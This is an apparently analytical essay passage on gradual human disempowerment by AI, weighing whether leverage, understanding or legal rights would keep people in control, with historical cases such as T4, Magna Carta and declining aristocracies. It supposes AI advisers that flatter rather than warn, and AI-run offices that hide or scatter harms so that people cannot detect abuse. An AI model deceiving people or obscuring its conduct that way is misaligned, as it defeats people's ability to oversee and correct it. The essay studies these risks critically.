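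This is a serious objection to the simple version of the leverage view, and to the quick reading of Emerson in which people have power over anyone who depends on them. It is less of a problem for Emerson's own account, because he counts dependence on both sides. Slaves depend on their owner for their lives, even though he may need their work.

The Nash formula can represent the same thing. Suppose an owner would get nothing without a slave's work, so his fallback is 0, and he can punish her refusal so harshly that her fallback is −100. They produce 100 together. The formula gives her −100 + 200/2 = 0, and the owner keeps everything. If she refused, he would lose 100, far more than the firm could lose if the free worker refused, but she would lose 100 as well.

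Defenders of the leverage view can answer that being needed gives people leverage only if they can also refuse and withstand the consequences. The cattle on the industrial farm were needed but could not refuse. A free worker with savings, a union and the legal right to quit meets both conditions, so she has leverage for as long as nobody can replace her.

This condition could make the leverage view impossible to disprove, because whenever a needed group turns out to be powerless, a defender can say that it must have been unable to refuse. To avoid this, the defender has to show separately that refusal was impossible or ruinous, for example by pointing to laws against quitting or to what happened to those who tried. Some groups may have failed to refuse because they didn't know how much others needed them, and those cases would support the comprehension view.

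Weber's example also suggests that people could lose their leverage while they are still needed, a different order of events from the one Kulveit and Drago mostly describe. Owners could not enforce their threats of punishment alone. They relied on overseers, patrols and militias, people who cost money and sometimes changed sides. Machines could make coercion cheaper and more dependable. A government that automated its police before its farms and building sites would still need farmers and builders, but it could stop them from refusing to work.

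### Would votes, shares and AI advisers be enough?

Tom Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and his colleagues. He agrees that human wages would disappear, but argues that humans will own the machines by default. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition should push their pay down towards the cost of running them, because they are easy to copy, and governments could tax anything they earned above that.

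Davidson makes a similar argument about governments. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems are honest and do what they ask, these people will learn in time that they are about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a way to prevent it. He thinks AI might well concentrate power among very few people. But he guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

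He puts little weight on ordinary votes, but he suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. He also proposes that the state could give each person a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without needing a new government decision every year.

Kulveit replied that shares are worth something only while a state enforces property rights, so people who live on capital depend on the state more than before. Davidson asked why this would be more dangerous than today, when wages and savings also depend on the law. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Wages give people something to fall back on when all their other claims to income fail. A law that forced everyone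 to invest would not replace that fallback, because a later government could repeal it.

The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, no matter how good their advice was. Davidson answered that this would make the people who could invest richer at the expense of other humans, but would not transfer wealth to AI. That seems right, but the people who could not invest would still be worse off.

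They also disagreed about the people at the top. Kulveit thinks the nominal head of a large institution often serves it more than directs it, much as British officials act in the name of a king who decides very little. AI systems that run a ministry would be loyal to the ministry. If they obeyed the president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested they might notice and not mind. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power and leave everything after that to AI, and rivals would have to accept similar terms to keep up.

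Davidson himself raised a problem with his AI advisers. Trying to write the strongest version of the opposing case, he imagined companies that found flattering AI easier to sell than truthful AI and stopped offering systems whose warnings made the companies look bad. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

The two sides disagree less about the fate of ordinary people than the length of their exchange suggests. Davidson accepts that states lose a reason to look after citizens whose work has no value, and that power could then pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He rejects the further claim that those few would lose control as well. A pure leverage view implies that they would, because nobody would need their work either. Davidson expects them to keep control through ownership and office, with obedient AI to enforce their claims.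 The two sides therefore disagree about whom the AI obeys and whether competition would ruin owners who insisted on staying in charge.

He also holds that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in power, so the real dangers are misalignment and the concentration of power. A commenter in the same discussion observed that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people stayed economically indispensable. This point connects the leverage view with Aghion and Tirole's model of the informed boss. When a benefits office's aims diverge from the residents', the damage depends on both whether anyone can detect the divergence and whether the office would face consequences for it.

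An honest adviser helps a president because people or machines carry out her orders, but the same adviser would at best help the claimant in version B write a better letter.

Davidson's case for waiting has the same problem. Because the process would be gradual, he thinks people could study it as it happened and respond later, with better knowledge and more capable AI. But if the leverage view is right, their bargaining position would weaken in the meantime. A city council that wants AI companies to pay into a permanent fund for residents would probably get better terms while those companies still need the city's workers.

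## The case that leverage works only when people understand enough to use it

Suppose the council gets its permanent fund, and the AI companies agree to pay it a share of their profits. Two years later, one company books its profits in another country and pays half as much. The city's workers could still hurt the company by walking out, but first someone has to notice that money is missing, work out who kept it, and persuade the others to act. People who hold the joint view think most uses of leverage depend on understanding in this way. They argue that a threat restrains an institution only if people are likely to notice abuse and respond to it. They conclude that people lose control if they lose either understanding or leverage.

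### What deters abuse

Economists developed a simple model of deterrence to study crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from any other use of his time. He keeps the proceeds but is punished if convicted. If he neither likes nor dislikes risk, he weighs the gain against the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of conviction.

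The same reasoning applies to a benefits office that could save money by wrongly refusing claims. Let *g* be the gain from abuse. The sanction, *s*, is the cost people can impose on a decision-maker who acts against them, and *p* is the chance that they detect the abuse and impose that cost. The threat deters abuse when

*p* × *s* > *g*.

If the gain is 10, the threat works in only one of these four cases.

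| Chance of detection (*p*) | Sanction (*s*) | Expected sanction (*p* × *s*) | Does it deter a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 | No |
| 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | No |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | No |

When the sanction is 15, better understanding could still solve the problem, because the threat works once *p* rises above two thirds. But if the sanction is smaller than the gain, as it is at 8, people can't deter abuse even if they see all of it, because *p* can't exceed 1. The formula puts no upper limit on the sanction, so even at *p* = 0.2, any sanction above 50 would be enough.

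Suppose residents in version A of the benefits office can impose a sanction of 90 but have only a 0.1 chance of detecting abuse, while residents in version B can impose a sanction of 10 and have a 0.9 chance. The expected sanction is 9 in both versions, too low to deter abuse that gains the office 10. In version A, a few good auditors might raise the chance of detection to 0.12, which would bring the expected sanction to 10.8 and deter the abuse. In version B, even perfect detection would raise the expected sanction only to 10, so the office would still lose nothing by cheating.

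In principle, then, people can make up for poor detection with a larger sanction. Becker saw why this appeals to governments. Police and judges cost money, while a harsher sentence may not, so a government could deter crime cheaply by catching very few offenders and punishing them severely. He thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries did roughly that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But he noted that juries may refuse to convict if they think the punishment is too harsh, in which case a larger *s* reduces *p*.

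Residents have less room than governments to make up for a low chance of detection with a harsher penalty. Becker counts a fine as almost no loss to society, because someone else receives the money, but prison is a burden on the public as well as the prisoner. A strike is more like prison, since the drivers lose their pay and the passengers lose their buses. Nobody would believe a threat to stop the buses for a year over a small cut in housing support, so residents would usually do better to improve their chance of catching the abuse.

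Becker also cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the number of offences usually depended more on the chance of conviction than on the severity of the punishment. In his model, this implies that offenders liked taking risks. This pattern may not hold for officials or AI systems. A cautious official, for example, would respond more to a small chance of losing her job than to a large chance of a reprimand.

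### Striking for the wrong reason

In Becker's model, courts punish only people who have committed an offence. Residents who don't understand their benefits office might also strike when it has done nothing wrong. If the chance of such a mistake is *q*, the office can expect to lose *q* × *s* even when it behaves well, and the threat deters abuse only if

(*p* − *q*) × *s* > *g*.

A sanction of 40 and a detection chance of 0.5 were enough to deter a gain of 10. But if the residents also strike three times in ten when the office is honest, *p* − *q* is only 0.2. Abuse then adds only 8 to the office's expected loss, which is too little to deter it. If they strike equally often either way, they can do the office great harm without giving it any reason to change. So the residents need to understand enough to tell abuse from bad luck. A larger sanction can make up for poor judgement, but only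 if people are at least somewhat more likely to strike when wronged, and every mistaken strike hurts them too.

### Why private understanding is not enough

One resident who correctly identifies an abuse still can't do much alone. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) describes the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) starts from the simplest society, with one ruler and two citizens. The ruler can defeat either citizen but not both together.

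Suppose a ruler's abuse does 3 units of harm to each of two citizens, and resisting does 1 unit of harm to whoever resists. If both resist, they stop the abuse and suffer only 1 unit each. A citizen who resists alone fails to stop it and suffers 4, while one who does nothing suffers 3. Resisting is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the other is more than one-third likely to join her. If each expects the other to submit, both will submit, even though they know exactly what the ruler is doing and would be better off if both resisted.

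*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) explains why citizens can't enforce a ruler's promises the way traders enforce each other's. A trader can refuse to deal again with someone who cheated him, but most people can't stop dealing with their government unless they emigrate. That leaves collective resistance, which can fail because groups disagree about what the ruler promised, or because the promise benefits only some of them. Leeson and Suarez conclude that limits on a ruler last only if they are clear and public, leave both the ruler and the citizens who agreed to them better off, and serve every group whose help a revolt would need.

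Leeson and Suarez test this on Magna Carta. King John ignored the charter of 1215 within 90 days, and England returned to civil war. The reissued version, which took its lasting form in 1225, did restrain the government. They find that only the later version met all their conditions. This is weak evidence, because they knew how each version had turned out before they judged it, and other things had changed between the two. The more popular explanation for the later version's success is that the English had grown used to government by council, partly because Henry III was a child for much of the period.

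Leeson and Suarez also mention a case in which clear rights did not help. In 1201, John confirmed a charter that let England's Jews hold land from the king, own movable property and travel freely. Edward I expelled them in 1290. The breach was obvious, but the charter benefited only one small community, so other groups had no stake in defending it. In the formula, *p* was close to 1 and *s* was close to 0. Leeson and Suarez describe the community as economically important, but by 1290 its usefulness to the crown did not protect it either.

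Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, imagine two buyers deciding whether to boycott a seller. Each gives something up by boycotting, and the boycott works only if both take part, but each has her own idea of what counts as cheating. Before joining, a buyer has to be confident that the other buyer and the seller expect the same judgement she does, and that they know she expects it too. Economists call this common knowledge. She needs it even if she judges the seller correctly and can guess how the other buyer will judge him. Hadfield and Weingast argue that people get common knowledge from an institution that publicly decides what counts as a breach, such as a court or the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland.

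Workers can sometimes deter abuse better by following one public judgement than by relying on their own, even when their own judgements are more accurate. Suppose a strike needs fifteen groups of workers, and each group, judging separately, has a 0.9 chance of recognising an abuse. The chance that all fifteen recognise it is about 0.21, so a strike that would impose a loss of 40 on the abuser imposes an expected loss of only about 8, which is too little to deter an abuse that gains 10. If every group instead follows a public auditor who recognises eight abuses in ten, the expected loss is 32. The example exaggerates the difference, since most strikes can survive the absence of one group, and groups that talk to each other do not judge separately. But it helps explain why a union might reasonably trust an imperfect official ruling over its members' own opinions.

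It also suggests a weakness in version B unrelated to leverage. Each resident gets a letter that explains her own payment very well, but the letter doesn't show whether her neighbours received the same cut or think it was unfair. A published table of every cut would explain each case less well but would make a joint response much easier.

Hadfield and Weingast accept that a common standard may be impossible if people's views differ too much, or if conduct is too complicated for anyone to classify consistently. An office that sets each payment from hundreds of factors could be too complicated in this way even if it hid nothing. They also observe that a government able to enforce any rule by itself could do without clear, public law, because those qualities are meant to help ordinary people take part in enforcement. This fits Lazar's account, in which governments publish laws partly because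 they need people's cooperation.

### Knowledge that makes people hard to replace

Understanding can also create leverage. The French sociologist Michel Crozier studied state tobacco factories in the 1950s and described them in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Rules settled almost everything, including pay and who got which job, but no rule could settle when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and nobody else could judge whether they were doing it quickly, so production workers and supervisors had to stay on good terms with them. The maintenance workers protected this advantage by passing on their skills in person, while the manuals and drawings disappeared from the factories.

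The maintenance workers' knowledge gave them power because nobody else had it. If the manuals had turned up again, the workers would have understood the machines as well as before, but the factory would have been better able to run without them. By contrast, what Weingast's citizens know about a ruler becomes useful only when others know it too. A group gains most from public knowledge of how it is treated and exclusive knowledge of its own work. A rule that forced every institution to document its systems fully would improve public knowledge of how the group is treated, but it might destroy the group's exclusive knowledge of its work.

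Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, tried to end this kind of advantage half a century before Crozier wrote about it. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he complained that workers could deliberately work slowly without being caught because managers didn't know how long a job should take. He wanted managers to collect the workers' know-how, time their movements, and turn the results into detailed instructions. Taylor was in effect raising the employer's *p*, so that workers could no longer withhold effort unnoticed.

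In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that employers gained power over workers when managers took over the planning and left workers only to carry out the plan. Employers could then control each step of the work and hire people at lower wages to do it. Critics replied that Braverman underestimated how much workers resisted and how much practical skill they kept that nobody had managed to write down.

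AI may be able to learn that remaining skill. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that older software could only follow explicit rules, and people can't spell out much of what they know how to do, such as riding a bicycle or recognising a friend in an old baby photograph. AI systems learn from examples, so a company with enough recordings of its best worker using her methods no longer needs her to explain them.

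In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from past conversations and suggested what to say to customers. Among about 5,000 agents, those with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled gained almost nothing. The study found signs that the assistant was spreading the best agents' methods to everyone else.

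This looks like Taylor's programme without the time studies, but the study measured output rather than bargaining power. The novices gained a skill. The experts are likely to lose bargaining power, because the company can now have novices use their methods without months of training.

Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that computers changed over the past four decades. Software took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work and left them the difficult parts. Their wages rose by 39% and their numbers fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, software took over the calculations that had needed training and left mostly counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13%, but their numbers rose by 175% because many more people could now do the job. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation rise in the expertise a job required went with an 18% rise in wages. An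 AI assistant that lets a novice perform like an expert would probably affect a job the way software affected inventory clerks' work, lowering wages and increasing the number of workers.

However, wages are an imperfect measure of leverage. Each inventory clerk became easier to replace, but a warehouse company with many more clerks may suffer more if they all stop working at once. So the loss of exclusive skills could weaken small groups of experts but leave a large workforce with some collective power, provided the workers can solve Weingast's coordination problem. They would lose that power too if machines took over the counting and stocking.

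AI also differs from Taylor's programme in who gains the understanding. Taylor's managers learned what the workers knew, so they gained knowledge and power together. A company that trains AI on its agents' conversations can gain power over the agents without any manager learning how they did their work. If the agents then leave, the company may depend on whichever supplier can repair the AI, much as Crozier's supervisors depended on the maintenance workers.

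### How much understanding does a strike need?

A claimant can file the right appeal without knowing how the office works. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, makes a similar point about a volume switch, which people can use without understanding the mechanism. A job applicant who learns that she was rejected because of weak references knows what to improve, even if she never sees the selection software.

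What she has learned helps her satisfy the system but not change it. If she thinks the employer gives references too much weight, she needs to know who sets the rule and what that person would lose by keeping it. Vaassen is mainly concerned with people's ability to plan their own lives, and what she has learned may be enough for that, but it is only a first step toward control in the sense used here.

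Strikers and rioters may need even less knowledge than the applicant has. Workers notice when their pay falls, and a crowd outside a bakery knows the price of bread. They can punish whoever is in charge without knowing why the price rose, and the threat can deter abuse if abuse makes punishment sufficiently more likely. Suppose bread becomes unaffordable in eight years out of ten when officials steal from the grain store, and in three years out of ten when they don't. If people riot whenever they can't afford bread, *p* − *q* is 0.5, and a sanction of 40 deters a gain of 10. A posted price also helps people act together, because everyone can see it and knows that others can too.

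This seriously challenges the joint view. It suggests that people can learn all they need to know from hunger, pay and prices, so a population with enough leverage could stay safe while understanding almost nothing about the institutions that govern it.

But whoever runs an institution can interfere with these signals. Officials who steal grain might borrow from next year's stock to keep the price down, so that riots follow in only five years out of ten. This lowers *p* − *q* to 0.2 and the threat fails, although the rioters are as strong and as angry as ever. An AI-run benefits office could interfere more precisely. It could spare the bus drivers' families and cut everyone else's payments by different amounts in different months, so that people have no common figure to complain about. Hunger is harder to fake than a price, but it comes late, and people can't tell from hunger alone who caused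 it.

Crude signals therefore work best against sudden harms that many people suffer at once. They work badly when harm arrives slowly, differs from person to person, or leaves people unaware of what they should have received. Personalised decisions make such harms easy to inflict, which is a reason to expect crude signals to become less reliable as AI takes over more of government. Field trials of information campaigns can partly show how much better people do with fuller information.

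Ending a strike also takes more understanding than starting one. The drivers can stop the buses as soon as their families' payments fall. But before they return to work, they have to judge whether the city's offer would undo the damage, and afterwards they have to check that the city keeps its word. The workers whose fund received only half of what one company owed had won their bargain but failed to monitor it. A union with one competent accountant might have caught the problem, so one person's knowledge can be enough if the other members trust that person.

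Voting can require less of people than striking does. A voter can help remove the council without knowing what it did wrong or risking her wages. But Weingast argues that officials must find it in their own interest to respect democratic limits. If they respect elections only because citizens would act together against anyone who ignored the result, a vote depends on the same leverage as a strike, and people whom nobody needs could eventually lose both.

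## The case that rights can protect people who are neither needed nor informed

Two-year-olds can't strike, vote or understand a letter from the benefits office. Yet in most rich countries they have a right to medical care, the law protects anything they inherit, and they will soon have a place at school. This is hard to explain if people whom nobody needs eventually lose their rights. If good treatment depended on comprehension, leverage or both, we would expect two-year-olds to be among the worst-treated people in society.

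People with profound cognitive disabilities are a clearer example than children, because a government that feeds and teaches children gets workers and taxpayers later. In the 1980s, a school district in Rochester, New Hampshire, refused to educate a boy known in court as Timothy W., whose disabilities were so severe that the district doubted he could learn anything. A 1975 American law promised schooling to every disabled child, and in 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that Timothy did not have to prove he would benefit. Nobody expected him to repay the cost of his schooling, and he probably never knew about the case.

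Few people defend a pure entitlement view, which would hold that rights like Timothy's are all people need in a world run by AI. Davidson expects votes and property to persist, but he also relies on honest AI advisers. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, comes closer to the pure view. In a January 2025 online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he suggested that people whose work had lost its value could live as retirees do now, on savings, investments and state support, while the law protected their property.

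Retirees are a weaker example than they seem, because they vote. British governments have promised since 2010 to raise the state pension each year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. They have kept that promise, apart from suspending the earnings part for one year, and the number of older voters is an obvious reason. Most pensioners also understand what they are owed and complain when they don't get it. Their good treatment therefore can't show that rights protect people who have no other protection.

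### What protects people who can't protect themselves

Timothy's mother brought the case on his behalf. Before the 1975 law, Congress had found that about a million disabled children got no public schooling, and parents' groups had organised and sued state governments to change that. So the right that protected Timothy existed partly because other people with votes and lawyers had fought for it.

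If all humans were in Timothy's position, no one would have a mother outside it to speak for them. AI advocates might fill that role, but Timothy's mother had a vote and standing in court that the school district could not take away. An AI advocate would have only the powers somebody chose to give it. The people it represented would also be unable to replace it if it proved disloyal.

Voters also protect disabled people out of something like self-interest. Anyone may have a stroke, develop dementia or have a disabled child, so a decent system of care works as insurance. The philosopher John Rawls made a stronger version of this idea into a test of justice by asking what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. In real politics, this motive protects people only if those making the rules face some of the risk, and no AI system will ever become a human who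 can't work. A system that expected newer ones to overtake it might want a rule that protects whoever falls behind, but it could just as well prefer one that protects only outdated AI.

Barnett puts more weight on general laws. He points out that the rest of society combined could easily kill or rob any individual, but people don't live in fear of this because society maintains laws that protect everyone. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give a reason why AI might help maintain such laws. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI, that could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. AI systems that profited from trade under these rules would have a reason to join together to defend the legal order against any system that attacked it.

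That reason might extend to humans. If a court let someone seize a pensioner's shares, every AI-run company would have reason to worry that its own property could be seized too. The worry would be strongest if the line between the pensioner and the company were hard to draw. If a government stopped enforcing contracts for people called Smith, people called Jones would worry that they might be next. But the line between humans and AI is unusually clear, and rulers have stripped one group of its rights while keeping the law intact for others, as Edward I did when he expelled England's Jews.

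Barnett's individual is also safe because everyone else is just as weak alone as he is, so they all need the courts. That would not hold in a society of capable AI systems and dependent humans, where the AI systems might need courts to deal with each other but have no use for a court that hears humans. Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep people out of their habitats. The comparison is a little unfair because humans, unlike chimpanzees, would write the first laws that the more capable group lives under, although others could still amend those laws.

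Moral conviction doesn't depend on getting anything in return. Many nurses and teachers look after people like Timothy because they think it is right, and they would still think so if he had no mother and they had no fear of becoming disabled themselves. Such conviction could therefore survive even if all humans became dependent, provided that those in power held it too. If AI were in charge, that would require getting AI systems to care about people and keep caring. Powerful beings have a poor record of treating weaker ones of a different kind well. In a LessWrong discussion about human disempowerment, one reader countered hopes of a benevolent superior species by pointing to the limited success of veganism.

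### The killing of disabled people in Nazi Germany

In 1939, killing a patient was murder under German law. That year Hitler's private chancellery began organising the secret killing of disabled children, and soon afterwards of disabled adults in institutions. The staff called the adult programme T4, after their address at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin.

The justification for T4 was partly economic. Its supporters considered the patients a genetic and financial burden on the country, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*. Cost-benefit calculations had already played a key role in German eugenics after the First World War, according to Consider the Source New York, an educational archive. T4 sent hospitals and nursing homes a questionnaire that looked like a statistical survey but put unusual emphasis on each patient's capacity to work. Teams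 of three doctors judged the answers. From January 1940, T4 staff took the selected patients to one of six killing centres and gassed them, usually within hours. The families received an urn of ashes and a certificate with an invented cause of death. By its own count, T4 had killed 70,273 people by August 1941.

Racial doctrine as well as money motivated the killings, so they do not show that uselessness alone was fatal. The killings in occupied Poland come closer to showing that. By the autumn of 1941, SS and police units there and in neighbouring regions had shot or gassed about 30,000 patients, largely to make room for ethnic German settlers, and the army and SS turned emptied hospitals into barracks and stores. The Holocaust Museum thinks the SS had mainly material motives for these killings, and nobody with any power over the SS objected to them.

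The programme was an open secret in Germany by 1941, and relatives and clergy protested in private and in public. On 3 August that year, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, risked his life by condemning it from the pulpit. His sermon appealed to law, conscience and self-interest. He said he had reported the killings to the prosecutor as murder, and he cited the commandment against killing. He also warned his congregation, whose sons were at the front, that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers who came home disabled.

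Hitler ordered a halt to T4 later that month. Galen kept his freedom, apparently because Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that the regime would lose Westphalia's support during the war if it punished him. The regime needed Catholic soldiers and workers, even though it didn't need the patients. How much the protests achieved is still uncertain, because T4 had by then roughly reached its original target of 70,000 deaths.

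The halt also covered less than it seemed to. *Euthanasia tactics*, a scholarly article on how perpetrators reduce public outrage, points out that the order exempted the killing of children. In August 1942 doctors and nurses across many ordinary hospitals resumed killing adults, using drug overdoses and starvation, and they continued until the last days of the war. Historians put the total for all phases at about 250,000, so most of the victims died outside the gassing programme that Hitler had halted. In Becker's terms, the organisers lowered the chance of detection but did not change the sanction the public could impose.

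After T4 officially ended, staff at Hartheim, a killing centre near Linz, murdered between 8,000 and 10,000 concentration camp prisoners, along with several hundred forced labourers from the east who could no longer work, according to DÖW, the archive of the Austrian resistance. These victims also had families, but the regime was not trying to keep those families' loyalty.

So the patients' right not to be murdered did little for them until people with some leverage found out and protested, and even then it helped only some of them for a while. This is strong evidence that people without power depend on third parties. It is weaker evidence about what an AI-run institution would do, since the men who ran T4 wanted their victims dead and a benefits office might have no view about its claimants. But in Poland, patients were killed for little more reason than a shortage of buildings.

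### From guardians to supporters

The law has since given disabled people much more than protection from harm. Traditionally, a court that found an adult unable to manage her affairs appointed a guardian to decide for her, usually according to the guardian's view of her best interests. In 2006, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else and requires governments to give them the support they need to use it.

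Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability wants to leave her care home for a flat of her own. A guardian could refuse to protect her welfare, because the home is safer. A supporter would explain what the flat would cost, help her think about who would visit, and help her move if she still wanted to. She might be worse fed and less safe in the flat, but she would have control over where she lives.

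In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention called on governments to replace guardianship with supported decisions. If nobody can find out what a person wants, even after serious effort, the committee wants others to act on the best interpretation of her will rather than on their idea of her interests. Peru largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018. Canada and Australia ratified the convention with declarations that they would still let others decide in some cases. For people who can't express any preference that others can recognise, the two approaches may lead to much the same decisions.

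This is the best evidence that a right can give control to people who have little leverage. But disabled people's organisations helped negotiate the convention, under the slogan "Nothing about us without us", so it doesn't show that such a right can appear without effort from the people it serves. Their members also understood very well what guardians had done to them. The control it gives is limited to a person's own life. The woman can choose her flat, but the convention alone won't let her change how the council pays for care. She also needs a supporter who is honest about the options and willing to accept a choice he thinks is foolish.

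### Kings who kept their palaces

British monarchs began with great power and lost almost all of it, but kept their titles, ceremonies and homes. In the exchange over *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit used the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had considerable influence over the taxes and could spend the money. The office still works in the king's name, but he no longer decides what is taxed or how the money is spent.

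The monarchy's power declined slowly. Walter Bagehot, a Victorian writer on the constitution, thought Britain was already a republic in disguise in 1867. As Prospect observes, he was premature, because the Crown insisted on a second general election during the political crisis of 1910 and seems to have influenced the choice of senior ministers as late as the 1940s. Elected governments now exercise the powers to make war, sign treaties and dissolve parliament, but these powers are still formally royal, so most of the monarchy's decline does not show in its legal powers.

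Another reader in the same discussion objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after civil wars that, by an estimate reported in Church Times, killed a larger share of the population than the First World War. James II tried to rule against Parliament and lost his throne. The American colonies broke away by force, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings knew of these examples and gave up their remaining power when Parliament asked. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others then surrendering without a fight. That is much closer to the familiar AI takeover scenario than to gradual disempowerment.

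The reader also suggested persuasion as a less obvious cause, since most of the best writers were commoners and some of the kings and nobles who read them sincerely came to agree with them. Someone else answered that medieval kings had lasted because the great landowners needed a referee for their disputes, and that this reason for keeping kings disappeared once they had enough power to rule the landowners.

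These explanations are more compatible than they appear in the exchange. A process can look peaceful because everyone can see who would win a fight. In 1911 the House of Lords lost, without bloodshed, its power to block laws outright, but its members gave way under threat. The king had promised the government that he would create enough new lords to outvote them.

The threat also explains why the monarchs were treated so well after losing power. A king who could still raise an army or rally his supporters had something to bargain with, so it was worth giving him a palace and an income in return for his cooperation. The royal family is therefore a doubtful model for people who have no such power left to trade. The example is also selective. When a LessWrong reader cited the comfortable heirs of Europe's nobility, another asked about the French royal family, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing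 dynasty.

### Landowners in an industrial economy

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, uses the history of aristocrats to argue against the idea that people could own the AI economy and live off it. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats in most societies held nearly all the capital and ran the government. Factories and railways needed enormous investment, so the owners of capital should have done well. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocrats had become minor figures, even in many countries where no revolution removed them.

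One reason was that capital changed form. Land had been the safe investment, and many landowners kept their money in it while factories earned far more. They could have tried to buy a share of everything, as investors in index funds do now, but most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into. Some factory owners started with a small loan and used their profits to expand, so they never needed much of the old families' money.

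Landowners also lost out because they didn't understand new uses of their land. They knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took almost everything a tenant produced beyond what he needed to live on. But they had no idea what a factory on the same field would earn. The factory's owner did know, and kept the profit that the landowners had not charged for. Millidge expects AI systems to gain from human investors in the same way, by understanding new kinds of business better than the people who finance them. Although his essay is about capital, this part supports the comprehension view.

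Millidge then argues that even small repeated losses of ownership would eventually leave people with very little. If people own everything at the start and lose 1% of their share with each generation of new companies, they own about half after 70 generations. He thinks that established owners have probably captured less than half of the new value in past transformations. If people lose half their share each time, they own about 3% after five generations, and faster growth shortens each generation.

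Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument for the opposite result. If AI does all the work and everyone has an equally good AI to invest for them, everyone's capital grows at the same rate and no newcomer can earn a fortune, so today's shares of wealth last forever. The two arguments differ mainly over whether AI systems would gain wealth for themselves. A LessWrong reader who accepted Millidge's analysis for unreliable AI thought that reliable AI would lead to the opposite result. In the reader's analogy, aristocrats who held a third of the capital would also have had a third of the industrialists and workers devoted entirely to making them richer.

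Millidge's calculation also assumes that nothing flows back. If people lose a fraction *m* of their wealth in each generation, and a government transfers a fraction *t* of AI-held wealth to them, their share settles at

*t*/(*t* + *m*).

With a leak of 1%, a transfer of 1% would leave people with half of everything, and a transfer of 4% would leave them with 80%. Arbel and colleagues rely on a similar transfer. They expect people to keep the vote, tax the AI-run companies and share out the proceeds. Like any income from the state, the transfer would last only while the government still answered to voters.

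Even without a leak, an investor with shares in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them, so she is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss. Millidge expects managers' advantage over investors to grow when AI runs the company, so that people might lose real control long before they lose ownership.

LessWrong readers also disputed whether the aristocrats had done badly. One thought their heirs were still very rich on average. Another replied that this counted only the survivors. He guessed that landed families made up about 1% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century. By his reckoning, if they had kept even a tenth of that share, about 68,000 people in Britain would live off land, far more than the roughly 1,500 nobles under discussion. These are rough guesses, and another reader asked for statistics on what became of aristocratic families. The dispute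 was about how many heirs still live comfortably, and nobody claimed that they still run the country.

### Is it bad to be overtaken?

Barnett accepts that people may lose relative power but doesn't think this has to be a misfortune. He argues that individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse as their class declined, because the economy was growing, and that nearly everyone else lived better. He adds that AI systems may have interests that matter morally. If they do, humans would have no more right to hold them back forever than parents have to stop their children from growing up. Millidge wants people to stay in charge, but he agrees that people can lose relative power and still live comfortably. He thinks a minor rich person with a country house today is probably better off than a powerful lord was several centuries ago.

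The comparison leaves out that the aristocrats lost power to other human beings. Factory owners and workers wanted food, houses and doctors, so an economy that served them also produced what the aristocrats needed. AI systems would need computing power and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. Property rights offer little protection against absolute disempowerment. If a pensioner's income doubles while her rent and heating cost five times as much, she is much poorer, even though nobody has taken her savings.

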